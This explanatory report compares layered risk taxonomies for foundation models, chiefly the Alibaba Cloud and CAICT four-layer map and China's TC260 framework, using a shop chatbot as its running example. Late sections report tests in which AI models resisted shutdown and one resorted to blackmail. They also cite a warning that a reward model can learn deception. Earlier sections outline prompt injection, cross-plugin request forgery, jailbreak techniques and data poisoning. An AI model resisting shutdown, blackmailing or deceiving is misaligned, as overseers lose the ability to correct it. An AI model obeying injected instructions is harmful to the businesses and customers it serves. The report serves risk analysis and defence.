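# Risk taxonomies for foundation models by layer: training data, model, system and application

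## What the layers are and why risks are sorted by them

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The language models in chatbots are a familiar example. Chinese sources call foundation models "large models" (大模型). A risk taxonomy is an ordered list of what can go wrong with such a model. A layered risk taxonomy groups these risks by the layer in which they arise, from the data to the model's use.

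Most frameworks of this kind use some version of four layers. The training data layer covers the collection, labelling and content of the data the model learns from. The model layer is the trained model and its algorithms. The system layer is the software, hardware and tools that run the model. The application layer is the service people use, including its inputs, outputs, users and setting. Chinese government bodies, Google, IBM and academic groups each draw the boundaries between layers slightly differently.

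### One chatbot, four layers

An online furniture shop that wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and returns will almost certainly not train its own model. A model developer has already trained one, starting from web pages, books and reference works. Models such as LLaMA 3 learn from well over ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), according to *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024), an editorial in a Chinese computing journal whose title means roughly "Large models, for good and ill". This text and the labels that people attach to some of it make up the training data layer.

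Training on the text teaches the model to predict the next word from the words before it. In a later stage, called alignment, the developer uses human examples and ratings to steer the model towards following instructions and away from harmful answers. The finished model belongs to the model layer.

After licensing this model, the shop needs servers, a connection to its order database, and a plugin, which is an add-on that lets the model call another program. The shop's plugin looks up orders and issues refunds. Its engineers also write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about tone and permitted subjects. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) point out in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that a model's input is often a mixture of the user's message, the system prompt and other material such as the earlier conversation. The servers, database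 connection and plugin make up the system layer. The application layer consists of the chat window, the customers typing into it, the filters on their questions and on the answers, and the terms of use. The system prompt could reasonably go in either layer.

| Layer | In the furniture shop's chatbot | Who can usually repair it | A fault that could arise there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web text, books and labels, plus the shop's old support chats if it trains the model further on them | Model developer and data suppliers; the shop for its own chats | The data contain an outdated returns policy |
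| Model | The licensed language model | Model developer | The model invents a returns policy |
| System | Servers, order database, refund plugin | The shop's engineers, the cloud host, the plugin's maker | The plugin fetches the wrong document |
| Application | Chat window, customers, filters, terms of use | The shop | A customer coaxes the chatbot into a promise |

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that she has 90 days to return a sofa when the real limit is 30. Any fault in the last column could be the cause. The customer loses the same amount of money in every case, but a different party has to fix the problem, which is the main practical reason for sorting risks by layer.

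The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022) distinguishes the AI producer, the AI provider and the AI customer, among other roles. The furniture shop is a customer of the model developer and a provider to the people who buy its sofas. It has to answer for a service whose data and model layers it cannot inspect. Developers usually keep their training data private, and Piorkowski and colleagues observe that a company licensing a model often has little information about it beyond documentation, white papers and public benchmarks.

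### Hazards, attacks and the word *anquan*

Safety engineers distinguish between harms, hazards and risks. A harm is the damage itself. A hazard, in the definitions that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) takes from safety engineering, is a potential source of harm, and a risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A refund plugin with no spending limit is a hazard, and the money the shop loses when somebody exploits it is a harm. If a bad refund happens once in 10,000 chats and costs 300 dollars on average, the expected loss is 3 cents a chat. Multiplying probability by severity is the simplest way to combine them, but it can give frequent small losses the same score as one rare, ruinous loss.

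AI taxonomies follow these definitions loosely. Piorkowski and colleagues describe risks as "unacceptable harms". Many entries that frameworks label as risks, such as a lack of variety in the training data, are hazards, because they harm nobody until something else happens. The taxonomies also cover a wider range of harms than traditional safety work, which concerns physical and environmental harm and, increasingly, some psychological harm. Lists for foundation models add discrimination, false information and lost jobs.

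Some faults occur without anyone intending harm. The *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (2024), from Alibaba Cloud and the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), defines a hallucination as an answer that looks plausible but contains inaccurate or invented information. It defines robustness as a model's ability to maintain its performance in all circumstances. A model that lacks robustness can fail in a rare situation unlike anything in its training data, or on an input that someone designed to make it fail.

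Other faults start with an attacker. In data poisoning, the attacker adds malicious samples to the training data or alters existing samples. A jailbreak exploits weaknesses in a model to get past its safety mechanisms, for instance by putting a forbidden request in a fictional scene, a cipher or a little-used language. Prompt injection manipulates the input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions, as when a customer sends the furniture shop a receipt with hidden text ordering a full refund. *亦正亦邪大模型* acknowledges that jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap. It distinguishes them by their target, which is the safety mechanism in a jailbreak and the prompt in an injection.

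Accidents and attacks matter more when the system can act. ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as anything automated that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts in pursuit of goals. In current usage, the word mostly means a system that plans and acts with tools rather than only answering questions. Once the shop lets its chatbot decide on refunds, the chatbot is a limited agent, and a hallucination can trigger a payment.

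Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety (no accidental harm) and security (protection from attack). The ISO/IEC vocabulary standard lists the two as separate properties. The foreword to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) compares 人工智能安全 with 网络安全 and 数据安全 in one sentence. A translator would normally write "AI safety", "network security" and "data security", so English readers would not see that the same word is repeated. The joint report with Alibaba Cloud has "Safety" in its English title, although about half of it covers using models to defend networks, data and online content.

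The Chinese frameworks can therefore put a biased answer and a hacked plugin on one list without seeming to mix two subjects, while an English-speaking company might well assign them to two teams. Readers who see "safety risk" in a translation have to work out from the entry itself whether an attacker is involved.

### What a taxonomy is for, and what makes one good

Sorting risks by layer helps people assign responsibility, as the sofa example shows, and choose tests. Piorkowski and colleagues propose mapping every risk to the parts of the system that contribute to it, and to the stage of development at which somebody can detect it, so that the people who know a part best can assess it while they still have the information. Some of the work can then be reused. If the shop later uses the same model to summarise supplier contracts, it can keep what it learned about the model and examine only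 the new use and setting.

A layer gives the location of a fault but not its seriousness, which depends on how the model is used. A low rate of false summaries may be tolerable for film reviews but dangerous for legal contracts. Piorkowski and colleagues conclude that a model's use determines which of its risks matter, and that no existing taxonomy is obviously the universally correct one.

A taxonomy also helps people choose safeguards. Repairing a fault only where it arises often fails. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past safeguards about half of the time. Developers have responded with defence in depth, which combines safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards. A company that sorts risks by layer can see which layers have no safeguard.

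A good taxonomy covers the risks that matter, has categories that do not overlap, and is applied consistently by different people. These criteria are hard to meet. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, an online list of 26 taxonomies, includes schemes with as few as three categories and one with twenty. The scheme with twenty comes from Anthropic's red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and the list's compilers judged two of its tags, "Other" and "N/A - Invalid attempt", to be uninterpretable. A catch-all tag ensures that every risk fits somewhere but gives almost no information about the risks it contains. Overlap is just as common. BeaverTails, a dataset for training and testing models, has one category that includes violence and incitement and another that includes terrorism, so a request for help with a bombing belongs in both.

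Researchers often measure agreement between two people with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two reviewers each spread 100 incidents evenly over four layers and agree on 70, chance would account for about 25, so κ is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.6. Layers are particularly hard to agree on because assigning one depends on knowing the cause. Two reviewers can both see that a customer received the wrong returns policy, but may well assign the incident to different layers if they have not traced the cause.

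### Sorting by harm and sorting by origin

Early work on language models mostly sorted risks by type of harm. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by DeepMind researchers, described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; harms from human-computer interaction, such as overtrusting a chatbot that seems human; and automation, access and environmental harms. It marked each risk as already observed or only anticipated.

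They finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and called it a snapshot in time. They left out models that combine language with images or robotics, risks that depended on capabilities several years away, and harms from the training process, such as poor working conditions for data labellers. A later taxonomy, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, also has six areas, but only misinformation and malicious use keep roughly the same names.

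Weidinger and colleagues then traced the same risks to their origins, so their report is also a precursor of the layered frameworks. Toxic and biased output comes largely from the training data. Misinformation comes in part from the way language models learn, because it is easier to build a model that mirrors associations between words than one that represents whether a statement is true. Environmental harm depends on how much computing power it takes to train and run the model, and malicious use depends on what people set out to do with it. The remaining two origins are the model's robustness and the accessibility of the applications that others build on it. The scheme has no separate category for a flaw in surrounding software such as the shop's refund plugin.

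Weidinger and colleagues use leaked private data to show that a risk can originate in more than one layer. The leak is a data problem because the private data should never have been in the training set, and a model problem because a more robust model would not reveal it. Developers can redact the data, train with differential privacy (a mathematical technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one record), restrict access to the finished product, or do all three. Weidinger and colleagues therefore treat the point of origin as only a partial guide to the remedy, and note that a fix further downstream is sometimes easier. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. Methods that reduce toxic speech have made models work less well for marginalised groups, which is easy to miss if the two problems are classified separately and assigned to different people.

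They assigned much of the responsibility to the organisations that train models, reasoning that these organisations often built the applications too. The furniture shop licenses its model, so it doesn't fit that pattern well.

Researchers have not settled on one scheme since. *亦正亦邪大模型* traces causes to four stages (data preparation, pre-training, alignment, and inference, when the model produces an answer) and notes that research on the subject has no widely accepted classification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Effects on the labour market fit naturally into that arrangement but not into a layered taxonomy, because job losses don't arise in any single layer. Sorting by harm also suits the public and regulators, who see outcomes, while engineers need to know where to look for causes. Even a layered framework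 needs a list of harms for its application layer, where the output reaches people.

### ISO/IEC 5338, the life-cycle standard

Some of the layers have a source in an engineering standard. ISO/IEC 5338, which ISO/IEC (2023) issued for the life cycle of AI systems, extends two older standards, one for systems in general and one for software. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 5338 : 2023* (2024). It contains generic processes identical to those in the older standards, modified processes, and AI-specific processes with no direct basis in them. For a model that learns from data, the key steps are to

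1. set requirements for the model;
2. acquire and update data;
3. prepare the data;
4. train and tune the model;
5. test it before deployment;
6. deploy it;
7. test it again after deployment.

The last step exists because a model's answers can get worse even if no one changes the model. The shop's customers may start asking about products that did not exist when the developer gathered the data (data drift), or the shop may change its policy, which changes the right answer (concept drift).

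Under the standard, different organisations can be responsible for different steps, as in the furniture shop's case. Buying data is a weak point in this arrangement because the parties find it very hard to formally specify what makes a dataset acceptable. The standard doesn't prescribe a fixed life cycle, and its stages can repeat, overlap or run in reverse, as when a failed test sends the engineers back to design.

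The standard describes activities in time and does not define the four layers. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT used it as a reference but came up with their own division of a foundation model system into training data, algorithm model, system platform and business application. Acquiring and preparing data correspond well to the data layer, and training to the model layer. The seven steps don't separate system from application, because deploying the model covers both.

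## Alibaba Cloud and CAICT's four-layer risk map

The *Foundation Model Safety Research Report* (大模型安全研究报告) is the joint work of Alibaba Cloud, which develops the Qwen models, and CAICT, a think tank under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT plays a central role in the country's AI standards and safety evaluations, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. The two organisations began work in February 2024 and brought in 31 contributors, including Baidu, Tencent and SenseTime. At least a dozen contributors sell cybersecurity products, which probably explains why the report's advice on plugins is much fuller than its advice on bias.

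Alibaba Cloud and CAICT wanted to cover the basic safety problems that all foundation models share, so they started with general-purpose models, before a bank or hospital adapts one to its own work. They chose this starting point because the safety of the underlying model is a key factor in how the adapted versions perform. They divided the system into four components, from training data to business application, but did not argue for this division over others. The division becomes useful in practice only when they turn to remedies, because each component then has its own safety goal and safeguards.

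Alibaba Cloud and CAICT divide the risks in each component into key risks, which are both likely and severe, and general risks, which are neither. The map has 16 key risks: five in the data, four in the model, four in the platform and three in the application.

### The 16 key risks

A developer may acquire training data without permission, as the furniture shop would if it copied a rival's customer reviews from behind a login page. The data may also contain illegal or harmful material, which Alibaba Cloud and CAICT define to include trade secrets and personal details. CAICT's January 2026 governance report cites Tsinghua University research that puts the polluted share of the Chinese vocabulary in OpenAI's GPT models at 46.6%. Developers derive a model's vocabulary from text, so a polluted vocabulary suggests that the text was polluted too. The third data risk is poisoning. Someone might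 fill product forums with false stories about the shop's lamps catching fire, hoping that a crawler will collect them.

The remaining data risks can arise without an attack or a breach of the law. Low-quality data contain errors or noise, as when a catalogue mixes inches and centimetres without labelling the units. Data can also lack diversity. If all the shop's old support chats are with city customers, a model trained on them learns nothing about ferry deliveries to islands.

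The first risk in the model layer is weak robustness. Researchers at Peking University found that the phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree" could make DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. An attacker could use the phrase to waste the operator's computing power, but a computer science student could also type it innocently, so it is not always easy to tell an accident from an attack.

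The second model risk is hallucination. The shop's chatbot might describe an oak version of a table that comes only in pine. CAICT tested current models and found hallucination rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. The third risk is bias and discrimination. CAICT cites a June 2025 lawsuit alleging that a recruitment tool from the software company Workday instantly rejected applicants over 40 on hundreds of occasions. The fourth risk is poor explainability. If the shop's chatbot refuses one refund and grants another in a seemingly identical case, the engineers may not be able to tell why.

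Attackers can exploit flaws in the platform without touching the model's training. Machine learning frameworks, the software developers use to build and run models, may have vulnerabilities. The security company 360, one of the 31 contributors, found nearly 40 in software related to large models. Several in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, allowed remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run commands on the machine. The risk map lists development tools as a separate entry. 360's list includes a sandbox escape in Dify, a tool for building applications on models, through which code could break out of the closed area meant to contain it.

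The third platform risk is logic flaws in the system, meaning mistakes in permissions, access control or business rules. For example, a customer might change one digit of an order number and see a stranger's address. The fourth risk comes from plugins. If the furniture shop's chatbot has a plugin for reading web pages as well as the one for refunds, a page with hidden instructions could make the chatbot call the refund plugin. This attack is known as cross-plugin request forgery.

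The application layer has three key risks, which concern the output and the users, the subjects of most public argument about chatbots. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT define illegal or harmful output as content that threatens national security, public safety, ethics or the norms of an industry. A chatbot threatens public safety, for example, if it tells a customer to clean a sofa with a mixture of two products that gives off toxic gas. The definition does not grade these threats, so a breach of a trade association's advertising code falls under the same entry as instructions for a bomb. Harmful material can also appear in a model's reasoning, where a filter that checks only the final answer would miss it. According to ChinAI, when CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek R1, 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories.

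The second application risk is data leakage. Attackers may extract training data through the service, or users may reveal their own secrets, for example, when a shop employee pastes a confidential supplier contract into a public chatbot.

The last key risk is malicious use, where people break the law or ethical norms with a system that works as intended. AI Safety in China reports that in CAICT's tests of 15 open-source coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes. CAICT has also pointed to KawaiiGPT, a hacking tool that spread on GitHub in September 2025 and takes under five minutes to install. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* also cites an outside analysis that found such tools helpful to low-level hackers but technically underwhelming.

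Malicious use and harmful output overlap when, for example, a hacker gets a model to write malware, but their remedies distinguish them. Filters target harmful text, while account suspensions target the person misusing the model. In malicious use, the text may be harmless on its own, such as a polite message about a delayed delivery that a criminal sends with a false payment link.

### Goals, attributes and protected objects

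The risk map is one part of a larger framework that runs downwards from goals to attributes, protected objects and safeguards. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT took the overall aim, "safe, reliable and controllable" models, from Chinese national strategy and turned it into one goal for each layer:

- Training data should be safe and trustworthy. Nobody should steal or alter them, and they should reflect the real world.
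- The algorithm model should be safe and reliable, with expected results under specified conditions, and should remain controllable.
- The system platform should be safe and stable. Its operators should find and repair vulnerabilities in time, and monitor what passes between the model and its plugins.
- The business application should be safe and controllable, which means first of all that its purpose is lawful and ethical.

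The 13 safety attributes are properties that a safe system should have, drawn from ISO/IEC 22989, the Chinese national standard GB/T 41867 and other documents. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT do not match the attributes to the 16 key risks, but many of the matches are easy to make.

| Attribute | Meaning | Key risk in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The training data reflect the physical world and society as they are | Poisoned or low-quality data |
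| Diversity | The data cover as many kinds of case as possible | Lack of diversity |
| Accuracy | The model correctly meets the safety requirements set for it | No single risk |
| Confidentiality | Unauthorised people cannot learn the model's parameters, architecture or training process | Data leakage, in part |
| Accountability | The model and the parties involved answer for their actions and decisions | None |
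| Predictability | The parties involved can make reliable assumptions about the output | Weak robustness, hallucination |
| Fairness | Favouritism and unjust discrimination do not affect the results | Bias and discrimination |
| Transparency | The parties involved receive appropriate information about the system | Poor explainability, in part |
| Explainability | The system expresses the main factors behind a result in a way people understand | Poor explainability |
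| Compliance | The use, behaviour and output of the system obey laws and rules | Unlawful data, harmful output, malicious use |
| Reliability | The model behaves consistently and as expected | Hallucination |
| Controllability | A human or another external agent can intervene in the system | None |
| Robustness | The model keeps up its performance in all circumstances | Weak robustness |

The platform's four key risks are missing from the right-hand column. Security engineers usually speak of confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with the system) and availability (it works when people need it). Only confidentiality is among the 13 attributes, and its definition covers the developer's secrets more clearly than the customer's. A hacked plugin that issues false refunds has lost its integrity, but the closest attributes on the list are reliability and compliance. This is odd, given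 how many security companies contributed to the document. A likely explanation is that the attributes come from general AI vocabularies, while the platform risks come from the contributors' everyday work.

The safeguards protect four objects: the system, data, users and behaviour. The system includes servers, sensors, databases, models and development platforms. Data covers training data, test data and whatever users type while the system is running. Users can be people, organisations, accounts, programs or network devices, as long as each has a unique identity. Behaviour means the interaction between users and the system, including calls that the model makes to other systems. Under these definitions, an AI agent that contacts the shop's chatbot on a customer's behalf counts as a user.

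The four objects do not include people outside the system. If a fraudster uses the chatbot to write a scam message, they cover the fraudster, as a user, but not the pensioner who loses money. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT mention damage to society when they explain their goals, but a company that used the four objects as a checklist would overlook such victims.

### The safeguards for each layer

Alibaba Cloud and CAICT recommend handling most training-data risks before training starts. Crawlers should collect only open data, and developers should keep a list of known bad sources and record where and when they obtained each item. They need a contract for data they buy and consent for what their users type. Labellers must pass a test before they begin, and reviewers then check their work. Developers should also scan the finished dataset for poisoned data, private details and illegal or harmful material.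 For illegal and harmful material, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT rely on an official Chinese list of 11 illegal and nine harmful categories.

Developers should also test the data for diversity. One suggested measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)), which measures how far a distribution Q is from a reference distribution P. Suppose half of the shop's customers ask about deliveries and half about returns, but 90% of its training chats concern deliveries. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the chats were also split evenly. The shop can calculate this because it knows what its customers ask, but the developer of a general-purpose model has to guess at the reference distribution.

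Where data are scarce, developers can alter existing examples or generate synthetic ones, preferably mixed with real data. They should also build an alignment dataset that includes model answers approved by people, examples of attacks, and laws or rules that the model can look up.

The model safeguards start with tests for robustness, hallucination and bias, many of which use public datasets such as TruthfulQA. To resist prompt injection, developers can train the model on examples of attacks, mark the user's text with special symbols, or put the real task after the user's text. The main suggestions for reducing hallucination are to let the model retrieve facts from an outside source, train it further on correct answers, and show it worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. Retrieval can happen once, repeatedly during a long answer, or afterwards to correct the answer. A single retrieval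 would be enough for the furniture shop, since its chatbot only has to fetch the current returns policy before it answers.

Another method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers as they would. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT warn that the reward model may learn a deceptive strategy, so that the result only appears to be aligned. This failure is far more worrying than most of the 16 key risks, but they mention it only as a reservation about one safeguard and leave it off the map.

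To reduce bias, developers can adjust training, remove the parts of the network associated with discrimination, or change the inputs and weights when the model is in use. Methods for explaining a model range from measuring how much each input word influenced an answer to tracing what its artificial neurons respond to.

On the platform, developers should write code to a security standard, track open-source components, test for weaknesses, rehearse their response to an attack and control access. Each plugin should have as few functions and permissions as possible and should reject input in the wrong format. The system should ask the user for approval before a privileged action, such as deleting an email. A shop that followed this advice would give its refund plugin a spending limit and require an employee to confirm any refund above it.

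In the application layer, filters check both the question and the answer, using lists of sensitive words and classifiers (models that sort text into categories). For sensitive topics that the chatbot cannot avoid, the operator can write a fixed reply or train a separate model to give safe replies. If the output filter catches something, the system should offer a safe rewrite and also be able to end the conversation. Operators should also label generated content with visible notices or hidden watermarks that software can detect.

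The safeguards against malicious use include device fingerprints, limits on how often an account can call the service, extra login checks and tests that separate people from bots, much like those of an online bank. These measures can catch a stolen account or an automated attack, but they are much less useful against a patient fraudster with a genuine account and one phone, whose behaviour looks normal until somebody reads the messages. The list also includes user agreements and privacy policies, which mostly settle who is responsible after something has gone wrong.

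### One leak, four layers

Suppose the furniture shop trains its licensed model further on 50,000 old support chats. In one of them, a customer gave her name, address and her building's front-door code. Months later, a stranger gets all three out of the chatbot.

The problem began in the data layer, where nobody removed the personal details. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT recommend searching for such details with keywords and fixed patterns, but acknowledge that these methods miss some cases and raise false alarms in others. A phone number has a recognisable format, but a four-digit door code looks like a price or a year and can be identified only from the surrounding words, so they also recommend analysing the context.

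The model memorised the chat during training. None of the four key risks in the model layer describes memorisation. The closest is weak robustness against an attacker's prompts, but it fits poorly because the model could repeat the door code to someone who was not attacking it. Examples of data theft in the alignment dataset would help the developer test for this, though they could not show that the model had forgotten the code.

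Two flaws in the system's logic made the theft easier. The shop set no limit on the number of requests, so the stranger could send thousands of variations of the same question overnight. It also let anyone ask about addresses without logging in.

Finally, the stranger used the public chat window, possibly for prompt injection or membership inference. In membership inference, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, often from the model's unusually high confidence on that record. This can't reveal an unknown code directly, but it can help confirm a guess. The shop's output filter checked for obscene and political words and let a street address through. The incident matches an entry called data leakage only at this point.

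Deleting the door code before training would have prevented the leak. Login checks, request limits and a better filter would have made it less likely. The four layers are most useful in an exercise like this, because the shop can ask four different people what they would have done and get a useful answer from each.

Many real leaks, however, don't involve training data. *The Invisible Battlefield Behind LLM Security Crisis*, by the security company NSFOCUS, another contributor, counts five major breaches related to language models in January and February 2025. They exposed chat histories, credentials and API keys (the codes that let one program use another). The data leakage entry covers stolen training data and careless users, so the theft of chat histories from an unprotected database belongs under system logic flaws in the platform layer.

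### Rare disasters and missing controls

The division into key and general risks is the weakest part of the design. Probability and severity are separate scales, so they produce four combinations, but Alibaba Cloud and CAICT name only two. An accident that costs a billion dollars and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year has an expected loss of 100,000 dollars a year, the same as a fault that costs 2,000 dollars and happens 50 times a year. Neither is a key risk, and neither is a general risk if "the reverse" is taken literally. If "the reverse" instead means every risk that is not key, the billion-dollar accident shares a category with minor faults.

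In their closing chapter, Alibaba Cloud and CAICT describe rare disasters, such as robots, driverless cars and financial agents that malfunction and endanger lives or property, and systems in the chemical and nuclear industries that poison soil, sea or air after a fault or an attack. They also suggest that models may come to generate over 90% of the information on the internet, making the truth hard to find. None of these scenarios is among the 16 key risks.

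CAICT later adopted a finer scale. In a November 2025 safety report, summarised by AI Safety in China, it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. It rated loss of control over highly advanced AI as medium to low, with very high severity but low likelihood in the near term, and called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades risks as high, medium or low with an adapted version of DREAD, a computer security scoring method that considers factors such as the damage an attack does and how easily it can be repeated.

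Some placements are hard to defend even for common events. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT give unauthorised access to the platform as an example of a general risk. They also list unauthorised access as a result of system logic flaws, which are a key risk, so the same break-in has two ratings. Later evidence made the general rating harder to defend. In February 2025 the security company Qianxin (2025), also a contributor, reported that 88.9% of the privately deployed models it detected were open to anyone on the internet without authentication. Outsiders could use these models and in some cases delete their files. According to CAICT's January 2026 report, one cause was Ollama, a program for running models locally, which by default left a network port open without authentication.

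Data leakage appears on the map twice, as a general risk in the data layer and a key risk in the application layer. Listing it twice is reasonable, because stealing a dataset from a developer's server and extracting records through a chatbot are different attacks with different remedies. The lower rating in the data layer is harder to explain, because the theft of a whole dataset would normally expose more than the extraction of single records, and protection from theft is the first requirement in the safety goal for training data. Alibaba Cloud and CAICT publish no scores that would let a reader check the ratings.

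Controllability is part of the national aim, appears in two of the four safety goals, and is one of the 13 attributes, but none of the key risks is that people cannot intervene in a system. The malicious use risk does not cover this well, because it concerns systems that do what a person with bad intent wants. The safeguards include some controls, notably the rule that a user must approve privileged actions. But a company that planned its tests from the 16 risks would have no reason to check whether that approval step can fail, or whether anyone can stop the chatbot once it has started a batch of refunds.

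The best argument for leaving catastrophes out of the map is that Alibaba Cloud and CAICT set out to cover basic risks common to all foundation models. Whether a model contributes to poisoning a river depends on how a particular factory uses it. In 2024 most systems also did little besides answer questions, so a user could usually stop one by closing a browser tab. On this view, catastrophes belong in separate frameworks for chemical plants, cars or advanced agents, and the map is more useful if it is short enough for every company to use, even if that makes it incomplete.

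This defence works well for industrial disasters, but less well for controllability. Every operator of a foundation model needs to be able to correct it and switch it off, so losing that ability is a basic and common risk. It can happen on a small scale without the model resisting, for example when an engineer leaves the company with the only administrator password. The scope does not justify the double ratings either, because unauthorised access and data leakage are both within it.

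### CAICT's January 2026 report drops the four layers

In its January 2026 governance report, CAICT proposed a framework of "two horizontals and three verticals" (两横三纵) instead of the four layers. The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are development, deployment and application. Development covers training data and the algorithm model, along with model selection, alignment and testing. Deployment roughly corresponds to the system platform, and application keeps its name.

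Some safeguards also changed layers. Filters on questions and answers were in the application layer in 2024 and are now in the deployment layer. Access control moved from the platform layer to the application layer. A company that classified its safeguards under the older scheme would have to reassign these as well as rename its layers.

CAICT names four of its own earlier publications as the basis for the January report. The report with Alibaba Cloud is not among them, although Alibaba is one of the organisations that CAICT thanks for their help. The January report is therefore not formally a new edition of the joint one, and CAICT never explains why it dropped the four layers. It wanted a framework that companies could put into practice, which is probably why it chose development, deployment and application, since these correspond to things that companies do. CAICT observes that a firm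 using somebody else's model can only add filters or a knowledge base from outside. The furniture shop is in this position, and would find its duties more quickly under "application" than by working through two layers it cannot inspect.

CAICT's new scheme divides risks into problems inside the technology and problems that follow from its use. The report then discusses the difficulties of managing them within a company and across the industry. The new scheme is less helpful for finding the source of a fault, because polluted training data and unexplained model behaviour now share a heading. But it also covers harms that had no clear entry in 2024, such as emotional dependence on chatbots and the pollution of public information. CAICT notes that the news platform Jinri Toutiao blocked more than 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI content in 2024.

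CAICT now also includes loss of control, which it places among the problems inside the technology. It describes experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow it. It also cites a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of cases when it faced being switched off. CAICT had already listed "alignment resistance" as a frontier risk at the model level in November 2025, according to AI Safety in China. The 2024 map could have included a risk of this kind as a fifth model risk without any change to its layers.

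CAICT's testing still uses some of the older vocabulary. Its 2026 safety evaluations have five categories, which ChinAI translates as internal, platform, application, AI-empowered and infrastructure safety. Coding models come under internal safety, development platforms under platform safety, and AI smartphones under application safety.

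## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, versions 1.0 to 3.0

CAICT's newer division between problems inside the technology and problems that follow from its use is close to one that National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) drew in 2024. TC260 writes China's cybersecurity standards and has published three versions of a framework on AI risk, none of which is law. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came out in September 2024, the second version a year later, and the current one, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026.

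The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet regulator, guides work on the framework, but the drafting team has changed. TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre produced version 2.0 with contributions from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. The official release notice for version 3.0, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (网信中国, 2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre among the drafters.

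TC260 now sorts risks into three classes. Inherent risks are defects in the technology itself, meaning the models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and the environment they run in. Application risks arise when people misuse AI, carelessly or with bad intent. Derivative risks are the effects of AI on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control.

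An agent that picks a hospital department based on a patient's symptoms and books an appointment could pose all three kinds of risk. If it sends a patient to a clinic that does not exist, the hallucination is an inherent risk. If a scalper uses it to book the best slots and resell them, that is an application risk. If hospitals across the country replace their booking clerks with such agents, the job losses are a derivative risk.

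### Inherent risks: 17 entries under four headings

In version 1.0, TC260 divided inherent risks into those from models and algorithms, from data, and from AI systems, with 13 entries in all. Version 3.0 has 17 entries. Models and algorithms now have separate headings, and computing facilities and the running environment replace systems.

| Heading in version 3.0 | Risks | Closest layer in the Alibaba Cloud and CAICT map |
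|---|---|---|
| Model | Hallucination; unreliable safety mechanisms; injection attacks; behaviour that departs from expectations | Algorithm model |
| Algorithm | Poor explainability; bias and discrimination; weak robustness | Algorithm model |
| Data | Improper content; unclear origin; poor labelling; poisoning; improper handling, including leaks; false information about individuals; flawed synthetic data | Training data |
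| Computing facilities and running environment | Insecure computing infrastructure; insecure components; supply chain disruption | System platform |

Many of these entries match key risks on the four-layer map, but several go further. In its entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, TC260 criticizes both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, so outsiders can hardly audit them and users cannot adjust them. Anyone who downloads an open model can weaken or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy at once.

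TC260 also uses "poisoning" more broadly than the four-layer map does. It includes tampering with material a model consults after training, such as knowledge bases, web pages and an agent's memory. By this definition, someone who edits the web page where the booking agent reads clinic hours has poisoned its data, even though the training set is unchanged.

The entry on synthetic data covers slower damage, which happens when developers repeatedly mix a model's output into the training data of its successors. Rare cases drop out and errors build up. Suppose one patient in 20,000 has a condition that only a single clinic treats. Synthetic patient records could easily include no such patient, and an agent trained on them would send someone with the condition to the wrong place, with no sign that anything was missing. Synthetic data can also leak secrets, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct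 the real records from it.

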